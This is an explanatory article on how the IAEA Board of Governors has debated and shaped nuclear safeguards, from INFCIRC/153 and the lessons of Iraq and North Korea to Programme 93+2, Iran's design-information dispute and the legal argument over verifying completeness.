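# How the IAEA's Board of Governors has fought over new inspection methods, from the Additional Protocol to the State-Level Concept

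## The IAEA's inspection system and who decides how it works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. Governments founded it in 1957 to spread civilian uses of nuclear technology and to check that no state uses the technology to make weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, compare the results with the state's records, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. According to the IAEA, 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force in June 2025.

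### The treaty bargain and the kinds of agreement

Most of these agreements follow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. Under the treaty, five states that already had nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep them for the time being but must negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties give up nuclear weapons and in return keep the right to civilian nuclear technology and to help in acquiring it. Article III requires these states to show that they are complying by accepting IAEA safeguards, under an agreement that each state negotiates with the agency.

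A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. A 2002 IAEA booklet listed 49 states, out of 182, that had not yet brought such an agreement into force. By the end of 2024, three remained. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and have item-specific agreements, which cover only the facilities or material named in them. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements, under which each chooses which civilian facilities to open to inspection.

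The type of agreement determines how much the agency can conclude. For 2024, the IAEA could report only that the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan had stayed in peaceful use. It could not draw a conclusion about the rest of those countries' nuclear programmes. In June 2025, 144 of the 191 states also had an Additional Protocol in force. This further legal instrument, which dates from 1997, gives inspectors more information and access.

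### The Board, the Secretariat and the General Conference

The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, is the most important body for inspections. It approves every safeguards agreement and the safeguards procedures, and supervises how the staff carry them out, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024), a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. It usually meets five times a year. The outgoing Board designates 13 members, chiefly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 so that every region has seats.

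Governments have fought over seats on the Board since before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the quarrel to a 1955 US draft that reserved ten of 16 seats for the leading suppliers of nuclear material and technical help. India's delegate warned that domination by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. The founders settled on 23 seats spread over eight regions, and later amendments raised the number to 35. Members adopted another amendment in 1999, but it had still not entered into force in 2026, partly because two thirds of the General Conference must approve a change to the IAEA's Statute and two thirds of all member states must then accept it under their own constitutions.

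The Secretariat is the agency's staff under its Director General. It plans and carries out inspections, evaluates the results, draws conclusions and writes the reports the Board works from. The Board's rules place the Director General under its authority and control, but drafting the papers also gives the Secretariat much influence over what the Board discusses. The Director General can seek technical advice from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of experts from member states that has no power to decide.

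All member states meet once a year in the General Conference. It may discuss anything within the Statute, ask the Board for reports and recommend action, and it adopts resolutions on safeguards. The Conference formally ranks above the Board, but Fyhr (2024), a Finnish diplomat accredited to the agency, argues in *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development* that the Board is by far the more important body in practice, because a conference that meets once a year cannot steer daily work.

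### Consensus, and when it fails

Under the Statute, the Board decides most matters by a simple majority of members present and voting, but it seldom votes. The chair consults delegations beforehand, members speak, and the chair then reads out a summary of what the Board has decided. If nobody objects, the summary stands as the decision. Diplomats call this practice the "Vienna Spirit". No member has a legal veto, but a determined minority can use the practice to delay decisions.

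The Board may deliberately choose only to "take note" of a report, which means it receives the report without expressly approving the contents. Inspectors gained an important technique this way in 1995, when the Board noted the Director General's intention to have them take environmental samples, such as swipes of dust from surfaces, wherever they already had access.

Fyhr observes that votes have become more frequent, and 2026 fits that pattern. In June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand information on Iran's enriched uranium, as Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks* (2026) reported. In September, 23 members voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Before that vote, China, Russia and Iran argued that the agency had no legal ground for a referral and was politicising a technical question, according to LB.ua's *США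 провели через МАГАТЕ резолюцію щодо ядерної програми Ірану* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report.

The General Conference is also under strain. According to *Governing the Atom Brief No. 6* (2024), a guide from the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, it too tries to agree without a vote, and if that fails, most decisions need only a simple majority. Russia's mission in Vienna said that the 2026 session had adopted none of its five customary resolutions, according to RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026).

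A Board majority is more useful for acting against a single state than for changing the general rules of inspection. The Board can find by majority vote that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, but it cannot use a vote to make that state sign a new one. The Board therefore has good reason to win over reluctant states on general safeguards texts.

### What inspectors could see under INFCIRC/153

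The NPT required safeguards agreements but did not specify their content, so in 1970 the Board set up Committee 22, open to every member state, to write a model. The committee met from June 1970 to March 1971, and the Board approved the result by consensus in April 1971. The model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), is known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. All comprehensive agreements under the NPT follow it.

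Under the broad opening paragraphs, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and the agency has the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it. That mandate covers correctness (what the state declared is true) and completeness (the state declared everything). The procedures in the second half of the text are much narrower and mainly help verify correctness.

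Safeguards under INFCIRC/153 rely mainly on bookkeeping. The state divides its facilities into "material balance areas" and reports how much nuclear material enters and leaves each one. Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 180. The books then show 520. If a physical count finds 517, three kilograms are "material unaccounted for", and the agency must judge whether measurement error can explain the gap. INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to state this figure for each area, with its margin of error, as its technical conclusion. The method can reveal the theft of recorded material, but not the existence of material that was never recorded.

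On routine inspections, inspectors could go "only to the strategic points", places inside declared facilities that the agency and the state had agreed in advance were sufficient for tracking the nuclear material. The agency could ask only for the minimum information it needed. It normally gave a week's notice, or 24 hours at facilities with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, but it could make some routine visits unannounced.

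The amount of inspection was also limited. For a plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly maximum was 30 × √E person-days, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. The maximum for any such plant could not be set below one and a half person-years. A plant with 900 effective kilograms could thus receive at most 900 person-days of inspection a year, and a plant with 3,600 could receive at most 1,800. Committee 22 wrote these limits to protect industry from disruption and loss of commercial secrets, and to keep costs predictable.

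The agency could also request a special inspection at other locations if it considered its information inadequate. Officials came to regard this as a confrontational step that needed a compelling case. When the agency formally requested a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the government refused.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq was a party to the NPT with a comprehensive agreement in force, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared facilities for years without detecting a weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency far wider rights in Iraq under Resolution 687. Inspectors used those rights to uncover a large clandestine effort to enrich uranium and design a bomb.

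The fullest account of what this meant for safeguards is *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written at US national laboratories for the US Department of Energy. Iraq had declared three facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre, two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory. Elsewhere on the site, sometimes in buildings next to the inspected ones, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium from secretly irradiated uranium, tested and run electromagnetic equipment for enriching uranium, and worked on a neutron initiator, the part of a weapon that starts the chain reaction. Iraq also had larger plants at undeclared sites across the country, not all of them yet operating. They included a uranium conversion plant at Al Jesira, electromagnetic enrichment plants at Al Tarmiya and Ash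 Sharqat, and a centrifuge plant at Al Furat.

Inspectors at Tuwaitha had no routine right to enter the building next door. At least one government suspected Al Tarmiya before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have acted on the suspicion, because a special inspection would have required much stronger evidence.

Iraq broke its agreement by concealing nuclear material, but no one was required to report many of the signs that could have exposed the programme. INFCIRC/153 applies its full procedures only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of its own uranium concentrate at Al Qaim, below that threshold, and fed it into the secret plant at Al Jesira; the agency received no information about it. Iraq did not have to declare workshops that made centrifuge rotors or magnet parts, because they handled no nuclear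 material. Foreign suppliers did not have to tell the agency about the specialised equipment they sold. Iraq also did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so some of the large buildings under construction in 1991 were not yet due for declaration.

The agency was also poorly equipped to put together the clues it had. Its staff examined facilities one at a time and did not systematically read open sources. Several governments had tracked and intercepted Iraq's purchases for centrifuges in the year before the war, but they did not give the agency evidence that pointed to particular sites. Inspection teams later began taking swipe samples, having laboratories analyse single particles, and following intelligence from member states, which led them to hidden equipment and a store of programme documents. The programme had so many parts at so many sites that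 only an analysis of the country as a whole could make sense of it.

Rosenthal and colleagues blame both the text of INFCIRC/153 and the agency's practice. The distinction matters because practice is easier to change than a treaty. The text restricted routine inspections to strategic points, and lifting that restriction would need the consent of states. In practice, the agency also neglected open sources and rarely used its right to go back and check the design of working facilities. Rosenthal and colleagues credit the system with success on declared material and state that no significant diversion had occurred under an NPT agreement. That record covers only the places inspectors visited, not the undeclared work that went on nearby.

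### Ageing methods and inspected supervisors

Some of the limits that Committee 22 set in 1971 were reasonable at the time. Concentrating on purified material reserved inspection effort for the stages nearest to a weapon, when enrichment and plutonium separation were costly and hard to master. As these technologies became cheaper and more accessible, the technical case for the limits weakened. Later rules have also become dated. Mayhew's *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* noted in 2022 that the protocol's lists of reportable activities and equipment had not changed in 25 years, although it contains a simplified procedure for updating them.

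The governments subject to inspection have a say in any attempt to fix the inspection system. A safeguards agreement can change only if both the state and the agency consent, so an improved model text binds only the states that sign it. The Secretariat has some room to improve its methods under existing agreements, since INFCIRC/153 requires it to take full account of technological developments. But it works under the Board, whose designated seats go to states with advanced nuclear industries. Several of these states have a lot to inspect, and their governments may want thorough inspections in other countries but lighter ones at home.

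There is still a case for this arrangement. States admit foreign inspectors to sensitive plants partly because they have a say in the rules, and an inspectorate outside their control would probably have fewer agreements to work under. But it also means that reform depends on who is able to object. Rosenthal and colleagues list Iraq's inability to influence the agency's deliberations after its defeat as one of the circumstances that helped the reforms of the 1990s succeed.

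## Special inspections and early design information: powers the Board confirmed in 1992

After the discoveries in Iraq, Director General Hans Blix first tried to strengthen inspections by using rights that the agreements already contained. This was the quickest way, because the Board could confirm those rights at an ordinary meeting. In November 1991 the Secretariat sent the Board a paper, GOV/2554, with two proposals, one on special inspections and one on design information, the technical description of a nuclear facility that a state gives the agency so that inspectors can plan how to monitor it. The Board decided on both in February 1992.

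### Special inspections "on rare occasions"

The agency and the state must consult before a special inspection, and the agency gets access to further information or places only "in agreement with" the state. If the state refuses, the disagreement normally goes to dispute settlement. The Board can bypass that step if it decides that action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that the state has not diverted nuclear material. The Board may then call on the state to act without delay and, if the state refuses, report the refusal to the UN Security Council.

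The Secretariat stated in GOV/2554 that this right covered undeclared as well as declared sites, and that Blix intended to use it. He also planned a small unit, reporting directly to him, to continuously assess whether states' declarations were complete. Rosenthal and colleagues found little opposition to the right itself, partly because the Secretariat had consulted members informally beforehand. But Pakistan reminded the Board that safeguards agreements were voluntary and that each state would have to accept any change individually.

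On 25 February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections "when necessary and appropriate" and to have access to additional information and locations. It also said it anticipated that these inspections "should only occur on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues could not establish what members meant by this. Members may have expected few violations, and so few reasons to inspect, or they may have wanted the agency to use the power only as a last resort, even when it had reason to inspect.

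The added sentence did not change the conditions in the agreements, so a Director General with good grounds could still make a request. Its effect was more likely political, because a government that received a request could now quote the Board to argue that its case was not exceptional enough.

### The argument over intelligence

A special inspection is little use unless the agency knows where to look, so the Secretariat listed outside sources that could prompt one: scientific journals, data on exports of sensitive equipment, and information "collected by Member States through national means", meaning intelligence. Blix intended to invite governments to volunteer such information.

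This divided the Board. Opponents probably worried that the few governments with spy satellites and large intelligence services could steer inspectors towards their rivals, using evidence that the accused state could not check. The Board's decision mentioned only "additional information" and did not specify who might provide it.

Germany and Belgium protested after the chair had announced the decision. The German representative argued that the Director General had the authority and the responsibility to use all available information, whatever its source, once he and his staff had assessed it critically. Belgium had proposed wording on the subject, but the Board did not adopt it. The Belgian representative pointed out that the Secretariat had named access to all credible information as one of three essential requirements for special inspections. France took the agreed text to allow requests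 based on everything the Director General knew, but other members spoke only of additional information. The chair considered the matter closed because members had reached agreement in informal consultations.

The Board had thus neither authorised the use of intelligence nor forbidden it. That left the next move to Blix.

### North Korea, 1993

North Korea's comprehensive agreement entered into force in April 1992, and the government declared its nuclear material the following month. It reported separating less than 100 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990.

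The Board had not yet approved swipe sampling as a safeguards technique, but North Korea agreed when inspectors asked to take samples. The samples contained plutonium unlike any that North Korea had declared, and the particles suggested that the country had separated plutonium on three occasions. A former Secretariat official identified only as "Rich" described these results in an interview for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from PNNL, a US national laboratory.

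The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two structures near the reprocessing plant that looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste. The waste could help the agency work out how much plutonium North Korea had really produced. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), officials briefly visited one of the sites in September 1992 and saw what appeared to be a one-storey building under military control. The agency later received information that the building had a level below ground.

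North Korea refused further access, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. Agency officials answered that a military site was not exempt if they had reason to think it relevant. They added that their own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so they could not ignore what they knew about the two sites. This was a strong reply because inspectors needed the images only to decide where to look. A request based on American images alone would have been easier to dismiss as espionage.

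When the Secretariat presented the images, the Board was "stunned to silence", in the words of Rosenthal and colleagues, but it accepted their use. The Board thus allowed in practice the use of intelligence, which it had left out of its decision a year earlier.

Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. On 25 February the Board adopted a resolution, without a vote, that declared access to the two sites "essential and urgent" and called on North Korea to respond "positively and without delay". The Board set no separate date for access but told Blix to report back within one month. (Rosenthal and colleagues give a deadline of three months, which does not match the resolution's text.) On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It argued that accepting the inspection would legitimise American espionage and that the United States would demand "one military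 site today and another tomorrow". On 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

The Security Council also failed to secure compliance. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed to freeze its main nuclear facilities under IAEA supervision. The special inspection never took place. The special inspection power had some value because it turned a refusal into a formal finding within two months, but it could not secure access for inspectors.

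Before 1993 the agency had carried out only one special inspection, in Romania, whose new government asked for it to clear up its predecessor's activities. Since 1993 the agency is not publicly known to have requested one from an unwilling state. It did not formally request one even in Syria, where it suspected that a building Israel bombed in 2007 had been a secret reactor and the government refused follow-up visits.

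Some governments told Blix in the mid-1990s that he needed no new powers and should use special inspections. The official PNNL interviewed rejected this, arguing that the gap was "always information", not physical access. The 1992 decision on special inspections did not require states to report anything new, although the decision on design information did.

### Earlier notice of new plants

Comprehensive agreements require a state to provide design information as early as possible before nuclear material enters a new facility. They leave the deadline to the Subsidiary Arrangements, a separate document in which the agency and the state set out working details. The original version of the relevant clause, Code 3.1, required a completed questionnaire "normally not later than 180 days" before nuclear material first arrived. In practice, states provided the information between 30 and 180 days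 before. By then, inspectors could often no longer check parts of the design that are visible only early in construction. The rule had also let Iraq keep unfinished plants secret without missing a deadline.

The Secretariat proposed that states report a new facility as soon as they decided to build it. Britain, France, Russia and the United States endorsed the idea, which would not apply to them as nuclear-weapon states. China did not comment. The objections came mostly from governments that would have to supply the information or feared that the rule might spread to them:

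- Germany, with support from Canada, Cuba and Egypt, doubted that anyone could tell which information was relevant so early in a project.
- Bulgaria noted that foreign companies designed some facilities and would have to consent to sharing the plans.
- India and Zaire considered the earliest information too trivial to justify the expense of collecting it, and Mexico, Indonesia and the Philippines also raised the cost.
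- India and Pakistan, which had only item-specific agreements, preferred better enforcement of the existing rules in states with comprehensive agreements.

Brazil, speaking also for Argentina, proposed a compromise under which states would provide the information in stages. The text the Board approved takes this approach. When a state decides to build or modify a facility, it gives the agency a preliminary description, including the facility's purpose, capacity and location. It adds detail as the design develops. At least 180 days before construction starts, it submits a questionnaire based on the preliminary construction plans. A second questionnaire, describing the plant as built, is due at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

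If a government approved a reactor in January 2030, started building it in January 2032 and received the first fuel in January 2038, the agency might not hear of it under the old rule until July 2037 or later. Under the new rule, the agency would hear in January 2030 and receive a full questionnaire by July 2031. Inspectors could then watch the construction, and the designers could make room for monitoring equipment while changes were still cheap. The approved text also confirmed that the agency's right to verify a design continues after a plant starts operating and after it closes.

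The Board could not impose the new timetable alone. It called on all states with comprehensive agreements to provide the information, and asked them and the Secretariat to adapt their Subsidiary Arrangements where appropriate. Germany had the order of these two points reversed to make clear that the safeguards agreement took precedence over the Subsidiary Arrangements. The new clause became "modified Code 3.1". Under INFCIRC/153, the agency and a state can change their Subsidiary Arrangements by mutual agreement, so adopting the clause did not require amending the safeguards agreement.

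Some states were slow to accept the new clause, including Iran, which did so only in 2003, but acceptance became close to universal. By June 2026 Iran was the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that was not applying the clause, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The clause probably fared better than special inspections partly because a state can comply with a standard reporting duty without admitting that anyone suspects it.

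### Iran and the modified code

In March 2007 Iran told the agency that it was returning to the 180-day rule, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the 2003 change. The agency replied that Subsidiary Arrangements could change only by mutual agreement and that the safeguards agreement contained no mechanism for suspending them.

The text favors the agency's position, since a rule that both parties must agree to change would mean little if one could drop it alone. But Iran had found a weakness in the Board's approach. The Board chose Subsidiary Arrangements because they could be changed without a new treaty, which also makes it easier for a later government to claim that its country never properly consented. In 2009 the agency's own legal adviser told the Board that Iran was acting inconsistently with its Subsidiary Arrangements, but that it was difficult to say that following the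 older rule in itself breached the safeguards agreement. The agency had accepted that rule as sufficient for some 22 years.

The Security Council removed some of the doubt in 2010 by requiring Iran, in Resolution 1929, to apply the modified code. Iran resumed doing so under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped again on 23 February 2021. Since then it has announced plans for several new reactors without giving the agency early design information on any of them.

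In its resolution of 10 June 2026, the Board stressed that Iran's safeguards agreement "cannot be unilaterally amended or suspended" and described the modified code as a legal obligation. The European Union also called the code "legally binding" in a statement to the Board.

Iran's position in 2026 went well beyond Code 3.1. After the Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear facilities in June 2025, it told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it insisted that inspections could not resume while the United States was threatening further attacks, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, which drew on an Associated Press report. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that holding his country responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according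 to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

The attacks help explain why inspections stopped in 2025, but not the suspension that began four years earlier. An enrichment plant at Isfahan shows the effect of late notice. Iran told the agency about the plant shortly before the June 2025 war, and the fighting prevented the first planned visit. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Had Iran applied the modified code, it would have had to report the plant's location and purpose when it decided to build. By then the Director General was encouraging Iran to accept gradual steps towards the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

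### How trade reporting became voluntary

In January 1992 the Secretariat submitted its next proposal, GOV/2568, a plan to track nuclear material and sensitive equipment through trade and production. States with comprehensive agreements would report all their imports and exports of both, and what they produced and held at home. The agency would compare exporters' reports with importers' and check that equipment had reached its declared destination. The Secretariat recognised that this needed new legal authority and asked the Board to have a protocol prepared.

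Blix began to retreat before the formal debate. After an informal presentation in early February, he asked the Board to postpone the question of verification and to extend reporting to all states, including those with nuclear weapons. Many non-nuclear-weapon states welcomed the extension, and Britain and the United States accepted it. Canada, Russia, the United States and China doubted that the benefits of verification would justify the cost. Japan opposed the equipment proposals because they went beyond INFCIRC/153 and would require significant changes to national law. Blix responded by asking how much members would pay for confidence that the risk of proliferation was extremely small.

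The plan shrank with each revision, as the account by Rosenthal and colleagues shows:

| | January 1992 | May 1992 | February 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Exports, imports, production, inventories | Exports, imports, inventories | Exports and imports |
| Equipment and non-nuclear material | Exports, imports, production, inventories | Exports and imports | Exports |
| Verification | Checks at the places concerned | Only to clear up inconsistencies | Follow-up questions, with no new right of access |

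The Secretariat wanted to call the arrangement a "universal reporting system", but China, Mexico and Algeria objected that this name obscured its voluntary nature and suggested "voluntary reporting mechanism". The Board settled on "reporting scheme".

Members also argued over which equipment to report and who could change the list. The United States proposed using the lists kept by groups of exporting countries, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls. Mexico said this would amount to endorsing the rules of a small group without regard for importing countries. The Secretariat borrowed from the lists but avoided naming the groups.

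In February 1993 the United States suggested that later changes to the Nuclear Suppliers Group list should apply automatically unless a government objected within six months. This would have kept the scheme up to date with little effort, but it would have let a group of exporters change an IAEA list by default. The Group of 77, which represents developing countries, insisted that the Board approve each change. It won, and the chair stated in the summary that members would use the existing list "for reasons of convenience only".

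Most major supplier states had told the Secretariat they would provide significant parts of the information. The agency gained useful data without a new treaty, but it had no right to demand the reports or to inspect the equipment they described. Most of these limits carried over into the Model Additional Protocol four years later.

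## Programme 93+2: which new methods needed new legal authority

Until early 1993 the Secretariat took its proposals to the Board one or two at a time. A broader review had begun in September 1992, when Blix asked SAGSI, the agency's expert advisory group, how inspectors could meet the new demands at lower cost. In April 1993 SAGSI recommended environmental sampling, both inside facilities and at a distance from them, and systematic study of published sources, trade reports and information from governments. It also recommended that the agency rely more on the national authorities that keep each state's nuclear accounts. For suspected secret sites, it proposed borrowing "managed access" from the new Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets the host shield sensitive items while inspectors try to resolve their question.

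Some SAGSI members mainly wanted fewer inspections. The group suggested that the agency could check spent reactor fuel less often if it was confident of detecting a secret reprocessing plant. Inspectors regularly check spent fuel because it contains plutonium, but a state must separate that plutonium in a reprocessing plant before using it in a weapon. SAGSI did not say how much confidence would justify fewer checks.

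The Board generally supported SAGSI's direction in June 1993, but Rosenthal and colleagues record several worries. Germany thought the agency might come to look like an "international police force", and India feared "police on the prowl". Spain rejected any reform requiring a substantial budget increase. Algeria, India and Mexico objected to using the chemical weapons treaty as a model. Germany also said that most of the new arrangements would probably fall outside existing comprehensive agreements, so the agency would need a further agreement with each state. The United States already favoured new protocols for this purpose.

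### Seven tasks and the field trials

In December 1993 the Secretariat presented a two-year plan, Programme 93+2, to test these ideas and work out their costs and legal basis. It had seven tasks:

1. Calculate the cost of existing safeguards.
2. Look for savings.
3. Test environmental sampling.
4. Work more closely with national accounting authorities and obtain fuller declarations from states.
5. Improve the analysis of information.
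6. Improve training.
7. Combine the results into one proposal.

The Board took note of the plan. Under the chair's summary, any new measure had to either fit existing agreements or have the free consent of member states.

The Expanded Declaration would describe a state's whole nuclear programme, including research and future plans. Several governments drafted one as a trial. Canada spent two person-months on its first version, Australia one person-month and Finland three person-weeks, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995). Sweden and Finland also tested a package of new measures and estimated that their national authorities would spend 20 per cent less effort on inspections. The burden appears modest, but the volunteers were cooperative states with capable nuclear authorities.

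The sampling trials in 12 countries had a legal purpose as well as a technical one. INFCIRC/153 allows inspectors to use new methods if they are objective and have been shown to be technically feasible. Sampling had already worked in Iraq, but the Board insisted that the Iraq mission was disarmament under a Security Council resolution, not safeguards. The Secretariat therefore had to gather new evidence at ordinary nuclear plants. Its teams tried several materials and came to prefer swipes, because soil and vegetation were harder for different laboratories to handle consistently.

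In PNNL's interview transcript *Implementing Programme 93+2*, a former official who worked on the programme recalled offering every Board member the chance to read the full results of these trials in his office. Only the representatives of Iran and Israel came.

### Implied powers or explicit ones

The Secretariat presented its findings in February 1995 in GOV/2784, which examined the benefits, costs and legal basis of each measure. The legal analysis began with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires a treaty to be read in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in light of its object and purpose. The Secretariat described two ways of applying this rule to comprehensive agreements.

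On the wide reading, the agency has a duty to verify that a state has neither diverted declared material nor hidden other material, so the agreement must also give it the powers to do so. On the narrow reading, the agency may have that duty, but it can use only the powers stated in the text. Suppose inspectors want to know what a factory beside a reactor produces. On the wide reading they could ask, because the factory might conceal enrichment equipment, but on the narrow reading they could not, because no clause mentions neighbouring factories.

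Most governments that spoke on the legal question in March 1995 wanted measures beyond the existing agreements to require each state's explicit consent. Sudan, speaking for the Group of 77, noted that several measures went beyond existing arrangements and called for further work on the legal form. Egypt preferred the restrictive reading. France, speaking for the European Union, said measures beyond the agreements would need an "additional, explicit and voluntary commitment" from each state. This put the EU, which generally supported stronger safeguards, close to the Group of 77 on the legal question.

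Spain argued for a broad reading of the safeguards agreements. Its representative warned against excessive formalism and saw nothing in the proposals that openly contradicted INFCIRC/153. He suggested that the Board or the General Conference might adopt a declaration interpreting the agreements, so that formal amendments would be unnecessary.

The Secretariat replied that the Board could interpret the safeguards agreements liberally, but that officials should not read more authority into them than they clearly implied. Each agreement was a contract between the agency and a state, so the agency could not interpret it alone. States could permit extra measures voluntarily but could later withdraw permission. Officials therefore wanted a further legal instrument with each state.

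The Secretariat's position was cautious, but it went beyond the narrow reading by accepting implied powers where an existing duty depended on them. For example, INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to take account of how well a national accounting authority works, so the Secretariat concluded that it could ask how the authority operated. It also claimed a right to request records of past production, because it could not otherwise judge whether a state's opening inventory was complete. It found no comparable basis for questions about equipment manufacturers or nearby industry.

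The Secretariat also had tactical reasons for caution. The former official told PNNL that it was determined to avoid a reprimand from the Board for overreaching. Rosenthal and colleagues add that seeking new authority spared everyone a long and possibly inconclusive argument over which measures existing agreements already allowed.

### The March 1995 statement

The Secretariat had asked the Board to confirm that the purpose of comprehensive agreements was to verify the "correctness and completeness" of states' declarations and so provide "maximum assurance". The Board instead described the purpose as verifying that nuclear material "is not diverted to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". It said that the safeguards system should be designed to verify correctness and completeness, so as to give "credible assurance" that states had neither diverted declared material nor carried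 out undeclared nuclear activities.

The statement settled the Board's view that inspectors should not limit their work to what a state had declared. The Board endorsed the programme's general direction, but the chair noted that it had not yet decided on any specific measure for looking beyond declarations, or on the legal basis for one.

### The dispute over completeness

Lawyers still disagree over whether the IAEA may verify that a state's declaration of its nuclear material is complete if the state has no Additional Protocol. Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law, argues that it may not. Laura Rockwood, a former senior IAEA lawyer who helped draft the Model Additional Protocol, argues that comprehensive safeguards agreements have always required it to.

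Joyner's case rests on the limits in the text of INFCIRC/153, which provides for safeguards on all nuclear material, but "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement". Its narrower procedures deal mainly with material that the state has reported. The Board cannot enlarge a state's obligations by announcing a new interpretation, because the state is an equal party to the agreement. The Additional Protocol supports this argument, since states would have had little reason to negotiate it if the agency already had the powers it grants.

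Rockwood starts from the words "all source or special fissionable material". The duty covers everything a state must declare, including what it leaves out. Otherwise a government could escape safeguards on a stock of plutonium by failing to mention it. The agency's right to make special inspections also makes more sense if it may question whether a declaration is complete. The IAEA maintained in GOV/2784 that the drafters of INFCIRC/153 had considered completeness, and that practical rather than legal constraints had limited the agency's ability to check it before the Iraq case. Practice also supports her, since the agency pursued undeclared plutonium in North Korea, with the Board's backing, before any Additional Protocol existed.

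Rockwood has the stronger case on the duty to verify completeness, but Joyner has the stronger case on the means, because a duty to look for hidden material does not by itself entitle inspectors to enter any building they choose. Rosenthal and colleagues take a similar view of the means. They acknowledge that some Board actions suggest the agency might have authority to use the protocol's measures without a protocol, but they think the protocol's existence suggests otherwise, "politically, if not also legally".

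### How Part 1 went ahead

In May 1995 the Secretariat submitted GOV/2807, which divided the measures into two parts. Part 1 contained those that it considered lawful under existing agreements and practical to introduce soon. Part 2 contained those that needed new authority. The Secretariat still regarded them as one package and split them to speed up the work. The main divisions, as it set them out in a later version of the list in 1996, were:

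| Subject | Part 1: existing authority | Part 2: new authority |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Work with nuclear material at declared locations | Work without nuclear material |
| Past and future activities | Closed plants, old production records, early design information | Plans for developing the fuel cycle |
| Industry | No new reporting | Makers of specified equipment; exports and imports |
| Environmental samples | Places already open to inspectors | Places opened by the new authority |

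A few methods needed new legal authority only in part. The agency already had some access rights beyond the strategic points on a nuclear site, for instance, but needed new authority for access to the whole site.

Blix then had to decide whether to ask the Board to approve Part 1 or tell it what he intended to do. The former official recalled that Blix "really struggled" with the choice before deciding to announce his plan. In June 1995 the Board took note of the plan and urged states with comprehensive agreements to cooperate, on the understanding that the Secretariat would consult them individually about the arrangements and their concerns. Announcing the plan probably made agreement easier, because members could let the work begin without endorsing every step of the Secretariat's legal analysis.

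Governments soon described the decision in stronger terms. A draft resolution that the IAEA circulated at the 1995 General Conference referred to the Board's decision "to authorize" the measures. The resolution that followed asked the Director General to arrange for Part 1 at an early date "after consulting individual States".

Environmental sampling was the most important Part 1 measure. Processing nuclear material leaves microscopic particles that are hard to remove completely. If an enrichment plant has declared only uranium enriched to 5 per cent, inspectors who find a particle enriched to 60 per cent have reason to ask questions. India and China had questioned the technical and legal basis for sampling in 1994. The Secretariat relied on paragraph 74 of INFCIRC/153, which lists what inspectors may do. Paragraph 74(d) covers surveillance, and paragraph 74(e) covers "other objective methods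 which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". The field trials demonstrated that sampling was technically feasible.

Paragraph 74 allowed inspectors to use a new technique in places they could already visit, but it did not give them the right to enter an undeclared workshop.

The Secretariat began with enrichment plants and hot cells, the shielded rooms where staff handle highly radioactive material. It took the first baseline samples at two facilities in February and March 1996. It also equipped a clean laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and expected to have trained about 100 inspectors by September, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996). Experts from member states reviewed the procedures for keeping samples anonymous and results confidential.

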